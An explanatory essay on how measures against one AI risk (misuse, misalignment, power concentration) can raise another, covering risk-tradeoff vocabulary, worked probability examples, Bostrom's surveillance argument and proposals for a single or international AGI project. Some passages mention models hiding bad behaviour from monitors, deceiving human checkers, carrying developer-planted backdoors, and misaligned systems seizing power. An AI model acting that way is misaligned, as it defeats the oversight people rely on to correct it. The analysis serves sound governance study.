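# How responses to one AI risk can raise another

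## What it means for a response to one AI risk to raise another

A risk tradeoff occurs when a measure that lowers one risk raises another. The idea comes from the study of health, safety and environmental regulation, where analysts have applied it to subjects such as medicines, pesticides and car design. It also applies to AI. When a developer lets only a few approved companies use its strongest model, it makes the model harder for attackers to reach but gives those companies an advantage over everyone else. When a government rushes to respond to a rival's AI-assisted attack, its engineers may have less time to make their own systems safe.

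A measure may greatly reduce one AI risk while slightly raising another, leaving people safer overall. It can also add more danger than it removes. Telling these outcomes apart requires defined terms, a little probability and a standard of evidence.

### Where the risks come from

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the dangers of very capable AI largely by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a person intends the harm, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that human checkers don't catch. More broadly, a misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. An accident, which the paper calls a mistake,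 involves no bad intent. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. No single party is at fault, and correcting one person's behaviour or one system's aims would not have prevented the harm.

The structural category goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that discussions of misuse and accidents consider only the last step in a causal chain. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They point to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to work, but engineers had switched the brake off, fearing that an oversensitive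 one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. Competitive pressure therefore helped cause an accident, which shows that the categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues also say of theirs. Reserving the word "structural" for risks in which structural causes matter most would give the category vague edges, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out.

Power concentration is mainly a structural risk. It occurs when a few people, firms or agencies use AI to gain control over others while the checks on them weaken, and it can happen without anyone planning it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list monopolistic markets among the possible structural harms, because AI may bring increasing returns to scale, which favour big companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the centralization of power ranked among the most important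 AI risks.

But people can also concentrate power on purpose. A government that uses AI to track and silence its opponents is misusing AI and concentrating power at the same time. Shah and colleagues' paper defines misuse as a user acting against the developer's wishes, which excludes a developer that uses its own model against the public. For studying tradeoffs, it is better to define misuse more widely, as anyone deliberately using AI to do harm. Otherwise, a measure that locked out criminals but emboldened the people who control AI would appear to have reduced misuse, when some of it had only shifted to those people.

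Much of the argument concerns who gets access to models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In a gated release, only users whom the developer or a government has approved can use the model. Shah and colleagues recommend restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. Centralization is the broader term for moving AI development, or decisions about access to it, into fewer hands. It differs from power concentration. A single, heavily supervised laboratory would be centralized, but whether it also concentrated power would depend on how effective the supervision was.

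### Target risks, countervailing risks and four kinds of tradeoff

The standard vocabulary comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book of case studies on health and the environment. The target risk is the one a measure is meant to lower, and a countervailing risk is one that the same measure raises. Graham and Wiener sorted tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. *Solar Radiation Modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, 2022), a report on proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, sets out the four resulting types.

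In a risk offset, the countervailing risk is the same kind as the target risk and affects the same people. For example, developers can use a monitor to detect a model's bad behaviour during training. Shah and colleagues advise caution about training the model on the monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Misalignment would then be both the target risk and the countervailing risk, and the same users would bear both.

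A risk transfer moves the same kind of risk onto different people. Suppose a developer gives a model that is good at finding software flaws only to large companies, which repair their systems. Attackers with other tools could then turn to hospitals and small firms that never got access. In a risk substitution, the same people face a different kind of risk. For example, a government might restrict the most capable models to a few licensed developers, which lowers the public's risk from criminals but raises its risk from the licensees or the officials who license them. A risk transformation changes both the kind of risk and the people who face it. Suppose one country denies advanced chips to another to protect its own citizens from military uses of AI. Developers in the other country might cut their testing to catch up, and their customers would suffer more accidents. These hypothetical examples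 illustrate the three terms, but evidence is needed to establish whether anything like them has happened.

These distinctions matter because some types are much harder to judge than others. In an offset, the same people gain and lose, and both the gain and the loss can be measured on the same scale. A transfer raises a question of fairness even when the total harm decreases. A substitution requires comparing unlike harms, such as a cyberattack and the loss of political freedom, and a transformation raises both problems. According to *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of their book, Graham and Wiener also thought regulators were especially likely to overlook risks to people outside their jurisdiction.

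A safety measure can create a countervailing risk by changing how people behave. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity seem safer. For example, a company might trust its monitor so much that it gives a model responsibilities it would otherwise have withheld. It is easy to assume that this happens, but harder to find evidence of it. A similar worry in climate policy is that governments will relax their emissions cuts if they expect to rely on reflecting sunlight instead. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, call the research on this mixed, with many studies finding no effect or even the opposite one.

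A countervailing risk also differs from the loss of time or resources for other work. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, explains the difference with a medical comparison. A hospital that treats one patient has less time for another, and more doctors would solve that problem. A drug with side effects would still have them if it were free and unlimited. In AI, a safety team that spends a month on filters against misuse has a month less for work on misalignment, which extra staff could make up. Hiring would not fix a model that has learned to deceive its monitor, though either problem can leave people less safe.

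### Measures that avoid the tradeoff

Some measures, called risk-superior, lower the target risk without raising another, or lower several risks at once. Wiener's example is the car airbag. Early airbags saved adults but killed some children. He cites figures from 1997 showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults, while a "smart" airbag could protect both groups better. Wiener draws this as a frontier, like the curve economists use to show the most a country can produce of two goods. Society can move along the curve, giving up protection against one risk for protection against another, or find a better technique that pushes the whole curve outwards.

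*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) offers a possible example of a risk-superior measure for AI. It argues that races between developers raise the chance of all kinds of harm, so social interventions to slow the racing may be "uniform improvements". This is plausible as a claim about racing, but weaker as a claim about any particular way of stopping a race. Merging all the competitors into one project would end the race but also centralize development, whereas shared testing rules might slow everyone down without centralizing it. Whether a measure is risk-superior therefore depends on its design as well as its aim.

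Regulators with narrow mandates can overlook side effects. The most obvious institutional remedy is a single body that weighs all the risks together, but this can also create new risks. Graham and Wiener rejected what they called a "physician king" with power to settle every tradeoff. Esty thought them too timid and preferred the American judge Stephen Breyer's idea of a small expert group in the White House. Three decades later, Wiener and colleagues still list concentration of power and larger mistakes among the drawbacks of a single comprehensive regulator. Concentration of power is an especially awkward drawback for AI because it is one of the risks the regulator would have to weigh.

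### Shares and totals

An invented example shows how a measure can change the mix of risks, the overall level, or both. Take three possible catastrophes over some fixed period: a 10% chance of one from misuse, 8% from misalignment and 4% from power concentration. Total risk is the probability that at least one of them occurs. If they are independent, so that one happening makes the others no more or less likely, the chance of escaping all three is

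0.90 × 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.795

and total risk is the remainder, 20.5%. (Simply adding the three gives 22%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases in which two catastrophes happen.) A risk share is one risk's portion of that simple sum. Power concentration has a share of 4 out of 22, or 18%.

Suppose a response halves the risk from misuse, to 5%, and doesn't change the risk from misalignment. The change in total risk then depends on how the response affects the risk from power concentration.

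| Case | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration | Total risk | Share of power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 10% | 8% | 4% | 20.5% | 18% |
| Response without a side effect | 5% | 8% | 4% | 16.1% | 24% |
| Response with a moderate side effect | 5% | 8% | 7% | 18.7% | 35% |
| Response that breaks even | 5% | 8% | about 9% | 20.5% | 41% |
| Response that backfires | 5% | 8% | 12% | 23.1% | 48% |

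If the risk of power concentration rises to 7%, the response involves a tradeoff. It is still worth having on these figures, because total risk falls from 20.5% to 18.7%. Without the side effect, total risk would have fallen to 16.1%, so the side effect cancels about three fifths of the gain. This is why Felgenhauer and colleagues advise designers to reduce a countervailing risk even when it is smaller than the benefit.

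The response stops reducing total risk once the risk from power concentration reaches 9.05%. At that point, the chance of avoiding every risk is the same before and after the response. Misalignment is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving 0.95 × (1 − *p*) = 0.90 × 0.96, where *p* is the new risk from power concentration. When probabilities are this small, a cut of 5 percentage points in one risk offsets a rise of about 5 points in another. If the risk from power concentration reaches 12%, the response raises total risk to 23.1%.

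In the moderate case, power concentration's share of the total risk nearly doubles, from 18% to 35%, but this rise doesn't measure the damage done, because a risk's share can grow while the risk itself stays the same. In the case without any side effect, power concentration stays at 4%, yet its share rises from 18% to 24% because the sum of the risks falls from 22 to 17 points. Misalignment's share rises from 36% to 47% for the same reason, although misalignment itself is also unchanged.

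A change in a risk's share of the total danger therefore doesn't prove a tradeoff, and neither does a change in which risk is largest. Misuse was the largest risk at the start, and halving it made misalignment the largest. Any measure that reduces the largest risk enough will make the second-largest risk the largest. If power concentration now makes up more of the danger from AI than it used to, the reason may be that it grew or that other risks were successfully reduced.

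### What would count as evidence

To establish a tradeoff, someone has to show that the response made the countervailing risk higher than it would otherwise have been. Comparing the risk before and after the response is not enough.

Patients often get worse after medical treatment, sometimes because of the treatment and sometimes because they were very ill, and medicine has long struggled to tell which. Wiener describes how the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, used trained reviewers to separate harm done by care from harm done by the disease. They had to allow for how sick each patient was, since the sickest are more fragile and may also need the riskiest treatments. Similarly, AI developers have most reason to restrict their most capable models, and the firms that own those models may be pulling ahead of their competitors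 anyway. If the industry becomes more concentrated after a restricted release, the cause may be the restriction, the cost of chips, or the returns to scale that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe.

The comparison also determines how much of the harm to count. Workers who strip asbestos from buildings risk injury, but they would have faced some risk in other jobs too. Wiener notes that only the difference is attributable to the asbestos rule. Likewise, a small company shut out of a gated release has lost what it would have done with the model under the likely alternative. If the developer would otherwise have released nothing, the company has lost little.

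The alternative can also be worse than the present. Suppose that, without restrictions, someone had used a model for a devastating attack and a frightened government had taken emergency control of the industry. Compared with that outcome, a restriction that gave a few firms an edge might have reduced power concentration. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, and Wiener concedes that this is difficult to model even for ordinary regulation. When a catastrophe has never happened, researchers cannot count outcomes with or without the restriction. They have to look at earlier causes, such as who has access, how long developers spend on testing and whether outsiders can still check what an AI company does, and then argue from those to the risk.

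Proving that a measure backfired takes more evidence than proving a tradeoff, because it also requires an estimate of what happened to the target risk. Wiener and colleagues cite a study by Harding and others (2024) on cooling the planet by 1°C with reflective particles. It estimated that the cooling would save about 400,000 lives a year from extreme temperatures and cause 26,000 deaths from ozone loss and acid deposition. The countervailing risk is serious, but on the effects the study counted, the benefit is much larger. How often the harm exceeds the benefit has long been an open question. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, thought that many, if not most, safety measures worked without conspicuous shifts of risk, but added that no one knew how common the shifts were.

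### Where the arithmetic strains

The example assumed that the risks were independent, but AI risks are unlikely to be. A race between developers, for instance, could make misuse, misalignment and power concentration all more likely. If the three catastrophes in the example never coincided, total risk before the response would be 22%. If they overlapped as much as possible, so that the other two occurred only in futures that also contained a misuse catastrophe, it would be 10%. The degree of overlap can determine whether a response raises or lowers total risk. If the response in the example raised the risk of power concentration to 9.5%, total risk would rise from 20.5% to 20.9% with independent risks, but fall from 10% to 9.5% with the greatest possible overlap both before and after the response. Felgenhauer and colleagues note that when the same uncertainty affects two policies in a similar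 way, analysts may be able to say confidently which policy is safer without knowing how safe either one is.

Total risk also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. In the moderate case, the response removes 5 points of misuse risk and adds 3 of power concentration, which is a net improvement if the two harms are equally bad. But if each probability is weighted by the severity of the harm, the response makes things worse for anyone who thinks a power concentration catastrophe would be more than one and two-thirds times as bad as a misuse catastrophe. Someone might think so because societies recover from attacks but may not recover from an entrenched tyranny. Someone else might respond that deaths from an attack are irreversible too. Felgenhauer and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are value judgments and that cultures differ over them. Leaving the weights out is also a value judgment,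 because it amounts to setting them all to one.

Whether a response lowers overall risk can depend on the period considered. Suppose a gated release lowers the yearly risk from misuse by 1 percentage point for two years, until open-weight models catch up, but raises the yearly risk from power concentration by 0.3 points for ten years, because the favoured firms keep their lead. After two years, the release has cut risk by 2 points and added 0.6. The added risk overtakes the reduction during the seventh year and reaches 3 points by the end of the tenth. Evaluators in year two would justifiably call the release a success on the evidence available then.

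## The argument that preventing misuse concentrates power

To stop people from misusing a dangerous technology, someone has to control who can use it. The more people who could do harm with it, the more control is needed, and whoever holds that control may become a danger too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, worked out the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general and treats AI as one of several examples. Later writers have had much the same argument about a more immediate choice, whether the West should merge its AI laboratories into a single project.

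### How easy destruction leads to mass surveillance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In Bostrom's main example, an alternative history, anyone could make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide.

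Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, or reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

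Easily made bombs are one kind of black ball. A technology could also reward whichever state strikes first, give millions of people a reason to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster, or carry a hidden danger that nobody meant to release. Misuse by small groups leads most directly to surveillance, because Bostrom finds the milder remedies inadequate for it. He argues that halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would achieve little, since halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10% when a handful could be enough. Restricting materials works for some weapons but fails when the ingredients are widely available.

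That leaves policing good enough to intercept almost anyone preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every state do such policing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck whose cameras and microphones feed an AI system that alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output. The system would have to exist in advance, at least on standby, because a dangerous method might first be used only days after it is published.

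### How Bostrom treats the risk of tyranny

Bostrom says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks of such a system because they are already well known, and he warns that this does not mean they are weak. He does mention some serious ones. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a pernicious ideology took it over, no other country would remain to show a better way. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

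In an endnote, he adds that a centralized AI police force could remove the restraints, such as the fear of revolt, that now stop rulers from killing large parts of their own populations. He thinks the same technology would often weaken their motive too, but the police force could still lead to the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. He also suspects that stronger domestic control may make wars between states more likely unless there is a reliable way to settle their disputes.

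Bostrom suggests that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system works, and could show each official only the information that official needs. He also suggests that the protection might be worth an increased risk of totalitarianism, and that a careful system built in calm times might even reduce that risk by forestalling a worse one built in a panic. This last claim is the most interesting because it would make the system a risk-superior measure rather than a tradeoff, but it assumes that the system stays in good hands through the next crisis. Bostrom also notes that a well-run system could inspire imitations without its democratic safeguards.

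By his own account, then, the paper gives one reason for surveillance and global governance, and the strength of that reason roughly tracks the probability of the hypothesis. The paper does not establish whether they would make people safer overall. The reason also applies to a general capacity to deal with any black ball. Against particular dangers he favours narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These measures also concentrate some control, but only over a small part of one industry. The argument that preventing misuse leads to tyranny is much weaker where such measures are enough.

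### Merging Western AI development into one project

In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites this as a sign that the government may take direct control of development. The commission wanted to win the race to AGI, but a single project would also leave fewer places from which dangerous models could escape.

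Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined four effects of centralizing Western AGI development, either by merging all the projects or by closing all but the leading one, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson are fairly sure of the direction of two of the effects and unsure of the other two.

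| Effect of having one project | Direction | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less | How far regulation could curb racing anyway, and whether rivals also compete on safety |
| Racing between the US and China | Unclear | How pooling chips changes the American lead, and how China responds |
| Theft of models | Unclear | Whether stronger defences outweigh more determined attacks |
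| Power concentration | More | How concentrated power would become anyway, and whether checks on the project hold |

A merger may only modestly reduce racing among Western firms, because teams inside one project can still race each other. It would also lose some benefits of competition. Rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products when customers can tell the difference.

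The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might speed up American development, and a longer lead would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the US down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The merged US project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. If the government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, pausing would also be politically difficult, even with a comfortable lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares several strategies for governing AI, likewise expects a US national project to alarm other nations. But it also suggests that if the project's leaders decided their work was too dangerous, they could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt.

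A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection against theft, but it would also be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might come sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think merging projects is more likely to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the means and the strongest motive to steal them. For preventing misuse by criminals or terrorists, centralization therefore looks better than its "unclear" rating in the table.

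Their case against a single project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitor of similar ability, hardly anyone outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose abuse. Outsiders would also have less access to advanced AI, because competition pushes firms to sell better systems to more people at lower prices. The project would grow closer to the government, because the president has limited time and a single project would get the attention that several companies would otherwise share. Developers could more easily give a system a secret loyalty, such as a backdoor or a subtle bias towards their own interests, because fewer independent experts would be in a position to find it. In the worst case, a small group could use these advantages to seize power permanently.

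These mechanisms are plausible, but they rest on arguments about incentives, not on measurements. One of them may also work in reverse, because fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty. The harm from merging also depends on what would happen without a merger. If rising costs were going to leave one dominant company anyway, a public project might add little to the concentration of power. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that one company would inevitably dominate. They reason that if revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of developing it, a second project could enter and still cover its costs.

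Hadshar and Davidson's strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good. Their best guess is that it would be net bad because it would concentrate power, though they call this view very uncertain. They expect regulation to curb racing among several firms reasonably well, and expect China to respond to a merger by speeding up. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and their conclusion depends heavily on this figure. Suppose that merging cut the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth and added 2 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. The merger would remove 1 point of takeover risk for someone who put that risk at 10%, and 5 points for someone who put it at 50%, so the two could agree about its effects and still disagree about whether to merge. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that they have not modelled this comparison.

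### Do more projects mean more danger?

Critics of the analysis have applied Bostrom's urn to AI itself. Each project that builds AGI draws a ball, and some balls are misaligned systems. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one of three projects does so is about 14%. On this view, each additional project adds risk even if nobody is racing.

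The argument assumes that one dangerous system is enough for disaster and that a safe system built earlier offers little protection. To see how much this matters, suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of working out how to make its systems safe. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and the chance that all five do is 1%. Five projects are therefore far better than one if a single success is enough, because other developers copy the method or use the safe system for defence, but they will almost certainly lead to catastrophe if a single failure is enough to cause it.

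Real projects would fall between these extremes. They share published methods and hire each other's staff, so they would often succeed or fail together, which moves both figures back towards 40%. A single project can also draw many times by training one powerful model after another. Merging reduces the number of draws only if the project is willing to stop between them, which is doubtful if it exists to beat China. The balance may also change over time. While AI systems are weak enough to contain, one laboratory with a cheap and effective safety method could set a standard for the rest. Once a misaligned system could design weapons of mass destruction, a single careless laboratory might undo everyone else's work.

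Similar arithmetic supports the claim that one project is easier to secure. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project. With three projects, they might have to divide their efforts, lowering the chance at each to 33%, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds would still be 70%. To match the single project, the chance at each of the three would have to fall to 21%. But this too assumes that each theft succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the government gave all three projects the same defences, so that any attack that beat one would beat them all, the chance of a theft would be 33%, although a successful thief could take all three companies' models.

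The critics have identified a real drawback of having several projects, and it is largest in the cases where Hadshar and Davidson are least sure. But it doesn't settle whether to have a single project, because the power that project would gain is a separate danger. It could be used to stage a coup even if none of its models were ever stolen.

### Checks that a powerful project could discard

A single project could be held accountable, and Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to restrain one, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. Auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger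 an emergency pause. Employees with safety concerns could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case, and the project would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. The project would also have a plan for responding to an internal power grab.

Hadshar and Davidson also propose economic checks. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But they object that a project with enough power could ignore all such designs, including their own. A policy requiring a monopoly to sell access is easier to reverse than the market pressure that makes competing companies sell their products to survive.

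Taken literally, this objection would count against every constitution, since governments command armies and courts don't. Yet governments usually obey courts, partly because a ruler who wants to break the law needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them refuse. The objection is strongest when a project's AI systems can replace the people who might refuse, as in Bostrom's example of the AI police. Until then, a board and a protected dissent channel could do a lot of good, especially against honest mistakes and overconfidence, but afterwards a check works only if someone outside the project can still stop it. Several of Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards don't meet this condition. For instance, a division of the project itself would be in charge of the plan for responding to an internal power grab. The board would get its authority from Congress, which is outside the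 project, but Congress would have to learn of a violation in time and be able to enforce its decision.

### Several regulated projects, or one shared between countries

Hadshar and Davidson would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than push for a merger. If there are several projects, the government could provide or require strong security at all of them, and a central body could approve any attempt to train a much more capable model. To stop the leader from getting too far ahead, the law could require it to sell its rivals the trained parameters of models built with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This design addresses racing and theft while keeping competitors who can expose each other.

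The plan still leaves a body that decides who may train what. Hadshar and Davidson do not call this centralization, since several developers remain, but it is under the broader definition, which includes moving decisions about access into fewer hands. The approving body would not own any models, which makes it less dangerous than a monopoly, but officials could use it to favour friendly companies. Compulsory sales of parameters would also put powerful models in more places where someone could steal them. The plan also needs a government that can regulate well. Hadshar and Davidson point out that running a single project well would take the same competence, so a country that needs the alternative because its government would mismanage a merger may mismanage the alternative too.

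Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project meant to provide the benefits of a monopoly without letting any one country control it. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that Western governments founded to run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban all other frontier training and invite other countries, including China, to join.

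The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to pass any ordinary decision alone and to block any decision. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to build into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would therefore have to agree, so the five English-speaking countries would need at least one of the four chip-making countries. However, the draft treaty in the appendix omits the condition about founders. Under that draft, the US would need only about 15 more percentage points of the vote to pass a major decision, and it might get them from countries that depended on it.

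The physical limits may matter more than the votes. Half of the computing power would sit outside the US, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could disable the data centres, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model. These provisions answer the objection about discarded checks better than a board does, because a foreign government could act without the project's consent. But splitting the model protects stored copies better than the working copy, which has to be in one piece to run. Giving nine governments kill switches also creates nine targets for infiltration or blackmail. The proposal concedes that the US might refuse the switches and suggests letting each country destroy only its own chips, but then the other countries could not disable those in the US.

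Countries outside the project would be the most exposed, because the coalition could dominate them even if no single member could dominate it. This would shift the risk of concentrated power from members' citizens to outsiders. Outside countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, while those that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The author tentatively favours the plan but worries that it would bring more bureaucracy, worse decisions and more concentrated power than well-regulated private development. These doubts have grown since the first draft, partly because the author now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

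### Strengthening defences instead of restricting access

All of these plans accept that a few people must control the most capable AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects that premise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, and worry more about what people will do with it than about a superintelligence escaping control. They recognise that defences against one of these dangers can worsen the other. Limiting powerful AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market. Making AI widely available would spread power, but could unleash a superintelligence if one were possible.

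Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from attacks and accidents whatever their source. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) had made a similar case for adapting society to AI alongside controls on models. Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to explain why controls on models are not enough. A marketer and a thief can make the same request for a persuasive email, because the malicious part of the thief's plan lies elsewhere. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the stage at which an attacker has to buy materials. They add that restriction also creates a security problem, because if thousands of applications rely on one company's model, a single flaw exposes them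 all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that restricting access can delay misuse by only a few months, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that long. To delay it further, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and then ordinary paid access, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan see a precedent in encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages, then largely retreated, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. But a government can choose to hold a model back for three months and go no further. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help defenders, which was also a rationale for restricting access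 to Anthropic's strongest models in 2026.

One can accept much of the original essay's policy without accepting its view of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, calls its picture of AI as a mere tool deeply wrong but says its policy conclusions may be right. It argues that if AI is going to give attackers extraordinary abilities, it is even more important not to slow down the defenders.

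Resilience is the most likely of these proposals to be risk-superior. Better screening of DNA orders, faster software repairs and protection for whistleblowers would reduce misuse without giving anyone much new power. But building defences takes time, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk in the meantime. They also admit that governments have invested little in such work. This work requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with an order.

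Some attacks may have no adequate defence. Bostrom's easy bomb is dangerous because nothing stops the explosion once someone has built it. For AI, the disagreement is largely about whether attackers must pass through a stage that defenders can guard. In biology, both sides think such a stage exists now, which is why Bostrom's narrower measures resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's. If AI let attackers bypass that stage, the case for restricting the models would be much stronger.

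Narayanan and Kapoor also separate measures that would help in any future from those that could backfire. They put open model releases and competition between regulators in the second group, because these might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That advice is sensible for most policies, but an open-weight release cannot be reversed, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

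## The argument that preventing misalignment raises other risks

Developers can lower the risk of misalignment by making AI systems follow human aims more reliably, or by building them more slowly to allow time to find problems. Critics think both remedies can increase other risks. A system that reliably obeys would also obey a dictator, and a careful developer that slows down may let a careless one overtake it.

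### Obedient systems in the wrong hands

*Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, concerns AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned system, with goals of its own, might try to take control, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If the system instead did what its operators wanted, they could use it to subjugate everyone else. They could hardly do that with a misaligned system, because a long plan fails when the system carrying it out keeps pursuing a different goal.

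This looks like a dilemma in which alignment leads to catastrophe whether it succeeds or fails. The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment alone, because a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the danger depends on whose wishes the system follows. Developers could in principle align it with everyone whose interests count morally, which would leave no one outside that group for it to harm.

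Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might have goals close enough to ours that it never tries to seize power, yet be too unreliable for anyone planning a coup to use. Another half-aligned system might help a terrorist carry out one devastating attack and still turn against people later. We can't tell from definitions which of these outcomes a particular technique makes more likely, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the conflict as an empirical tradeoff, which may be large for some techniques and absent for others.

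A system is statically aligned if its goals match those of the people in charge now, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching theirs as theirs change. Imagine that a government trains a system to protect the power grid, and a later government orders it to cut off cities that voted for the opposition. A statically aligned system would keep protecting the grid, while a dynamically aligned one would cut the power. But the static system would also keep following its original instructions if they turned out to be mistaken, and it could become misaligned as circumstances changed. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or replace the systems' goals. Corrigibility protects against a bad first attempt at alignment, but it also lets whoever gains control of a system redirect it.

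### Three techniques compared

Developers now shape models mainly by training them on feedback. In the usual method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well on that prediction. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to someone planning an attack, and that training for harmlessness counteracts this but is fragile. Users get around it with carefully worded requests, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Anyone able to do that training can also use the same method to teach a model malicious aims.

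Whether feedback training raises the risk of misuse depends on what the trained model is compared with. A model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless is probably more dangerous in a criminal's hands than a raw model that barely follows instructions, but safer than one trained only to be helpful. Companies would want helpful products even if nobody cared about safety, so the second comparison seems more realistic, and it makes the tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse look smaller.

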